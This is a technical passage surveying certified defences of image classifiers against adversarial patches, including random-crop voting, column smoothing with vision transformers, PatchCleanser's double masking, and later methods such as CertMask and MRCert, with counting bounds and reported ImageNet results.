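A crop with sides of $s$ pixels has $225-s$ possible positions along each side of a 224-pixel picture. At most $m+s-1$ of them touch a patch with sides of $m$ pixels. The share of all crops that touch the patch is therefore at most

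$$\Delta = \Big(\frac{m+s-1}{225-s}\Big)^2$$

In the worst case, the attacker moves all of these votes from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2\Delta$. The winning label cannot change if its lead is larger than $2\Delta$.

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of the picture. With the 90-pixel crops of cropping-rescaling, the patch can touch crops at 121 of the 135 positions along each side, or 80% of all crops. The winning label would need a lead of more than 160 percentage points, so no guarantee is possible. With 40-pixel crops, the patch touches crops at no more than 71 of the 185 positions along each side, or 15% of all crops, and a vote of 65% to 35% is enough for a guarantee. The largest crops that allow any guarantee against this patch are 75 pixels wide, and they require a practically unanimous vote.

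Smaller crops are much harder for the network to classify, since a 40-pixel crop shows only 3% of the picture. The defender also has to count votes, because the proof does not cover averaged logits.

Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, derived certified bounds for a majority vote over random crops. They reported better certified accuracy and speed than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The defender has to allow for unlucky draws, because a central 32-pixel patch touches four or five of 30 random 40-pixel crops on average but sometimes many more. Classifying all 34,225 possible crops would remove this uncertainty but take much more computation.

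Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, avoid random draws with less computation. They keep one part of the picture visible in its original position and mask the rest. The visible part can be a square block or a full-height column, and it wraps around at the edges. A picture 224 pixels wide has only 224 columns of width $s$, so the defender can classify every one. A patch $m$ pixels wide touches $m+s-1$ of them, and the winning label has to lead by twice that number of votes. Their network may also abstain on a column that shows nothing useful, or vote for several labels at once.

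Levine and Feizi used columns 25 pixels wide and certified 13.9% of ImageNet pictures against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Accuracy on untouched pictures was only 44.6%.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) improved both figures by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can save most of the computation by skipping the fully masked parts of the picture. With 19-pixel columns, a 32-pixel patch touches 50 of the 224 columns, so the winning class needs a lead of at least about 100 votes. Their larger transformer certified 38.3% of pictures and labelled 69.3% of untouched ones correctly. It took 31.5 seconds to classify 1,024 pictures with the vote and 0.95 seconds without it. Using only every tenth column reduced the voting time to 3.2 seconds and certified accuracy to 36.9%.

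The counting argument fails against a faint change spread over the whole picture, because every crop then contains part of the change, so $\Delta$ is 100% and no lead is large enough. The attacks on cropping-rescaling were all of this kind. When Levine and Feizi attacked their column vote on CIFAR-10 with small changes to every pixel, the vote was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network. The Gaussian certificate has the opposite limitation, as it does not cover large changes to a small patch. Turning a 32 by 32 patch from black to white changes 3,072 values by 1 each, a Euclidean length of 55, which is far beyond any radius certified on ImageNet.

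### Masks that cover the patch

The strongest ImageNet results against patches now come from methods that hide a small part of the picture and classify the rest. *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The defender classifies the picture under each mask and, if all the predictions agree, returns that label. For each prediction that differs from the majority, the defender keeps its mask in place and adds each of the others as a second mask. If the differing label stays the same under every second mask, the defender returns it. If no differing label does, the defender returns the majority label.

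The guarantee holds if the network labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that covers the patch leaves the same picture as it would without the attack, so the network labels that picture correctly, with or without a second mask. If another mask leads to a wrong label, the defence rejects that label in the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and the network then predicts the true label.

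*PatchCleanser* certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch and labelled 83.9% of untouched pictures correctly. Salman and colleagues' column vote reached 38.3% and 69.3%. The improvement is plausible because the network receives most of the picture at every step in *PatchCleanser*, but less than a tenth of it in the column vote.

The guarantee still depends on suitable training. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the method to two networks trained in the ordinary way and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures. Training with masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Each certificate took 666 network runs, one for each possible pair of 36 masks, including each mask paired with itself. On ImageNet, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting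 Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense Against Adversarial Patches*, trained with masks placed where they do the most harm, which raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets the defender give up some certified and ordinary accuracy for speed, and its fastest settings run about as fast as an undefended network.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% patch with a single round of masks. It places the masks so that exactly six cover the patch completely. If the predictions disagree, the defender returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. The figure warrants caution because the paper's proofs show that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule returns the right label.

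Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the network predicts "dog" under all six covering masks. If the attacker makes it predict "cat" under every other mask except one, "dog" appears seven times and the majority label is "cat". An attacker may not be able to do this for a given picture, but a guarantee has to rule it out. The single round may not save computation either, since by the paper's formula it takes 1,176 masked copies for a 2% patch, more than the 666 runs above.

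*PatchCleanser*'s certificate applies only to a clean picture, but a deployed system doesn't know whether the picture it receives is clean. The votes avoid this problem. In a column vote, a large enough lead on the received picture guarantees that the original would get the same label, since the two differ in only one patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two-mask method can never certify a picture whose label a patch has already changed. Its own method checks combinations of up to four masks, and certified 35.1% of ImageNet pictures in this harder setting, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the area in the earlier comparison.
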